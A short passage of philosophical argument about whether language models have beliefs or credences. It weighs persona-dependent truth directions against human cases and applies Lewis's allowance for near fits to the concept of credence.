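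A deeper difference from human belief could be that a model's states depend on the character it is playing. An actor who plays a flat-earther keeps his own opinion and will still book a flight around the world. If a model's truth direction changes with its persona, the model may have no opinion apart from the persona's. Some people come close to this, believing one thing at church and another at work, and we hesitate to say what they really think. But few people change their minds about the shape of the Earth because someone asked them to. A model that did so in its inferences and choices as well as its talk would be responding to something other than evidence. The reports of a persona-relative truth direction don't yet show this, because the direction may track what the character would say while another state tracks what is true.

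We attribute credences to people without having found a state in the brain that changes with evidence, spreads to related opinions and weights choices. Requiring such a state before attributing any credence to a model holds models to a higher standard than people. The usual justification is that we shaped the concept to fit people, so they have credences if anything does. That would still be true if several loosely connected states turned out to play this role together in human brains, because Lewis's allowance for near fits would let "credence" name the whole arrangement. But the word would then apply equally well to a model with an equally loose arrangement.
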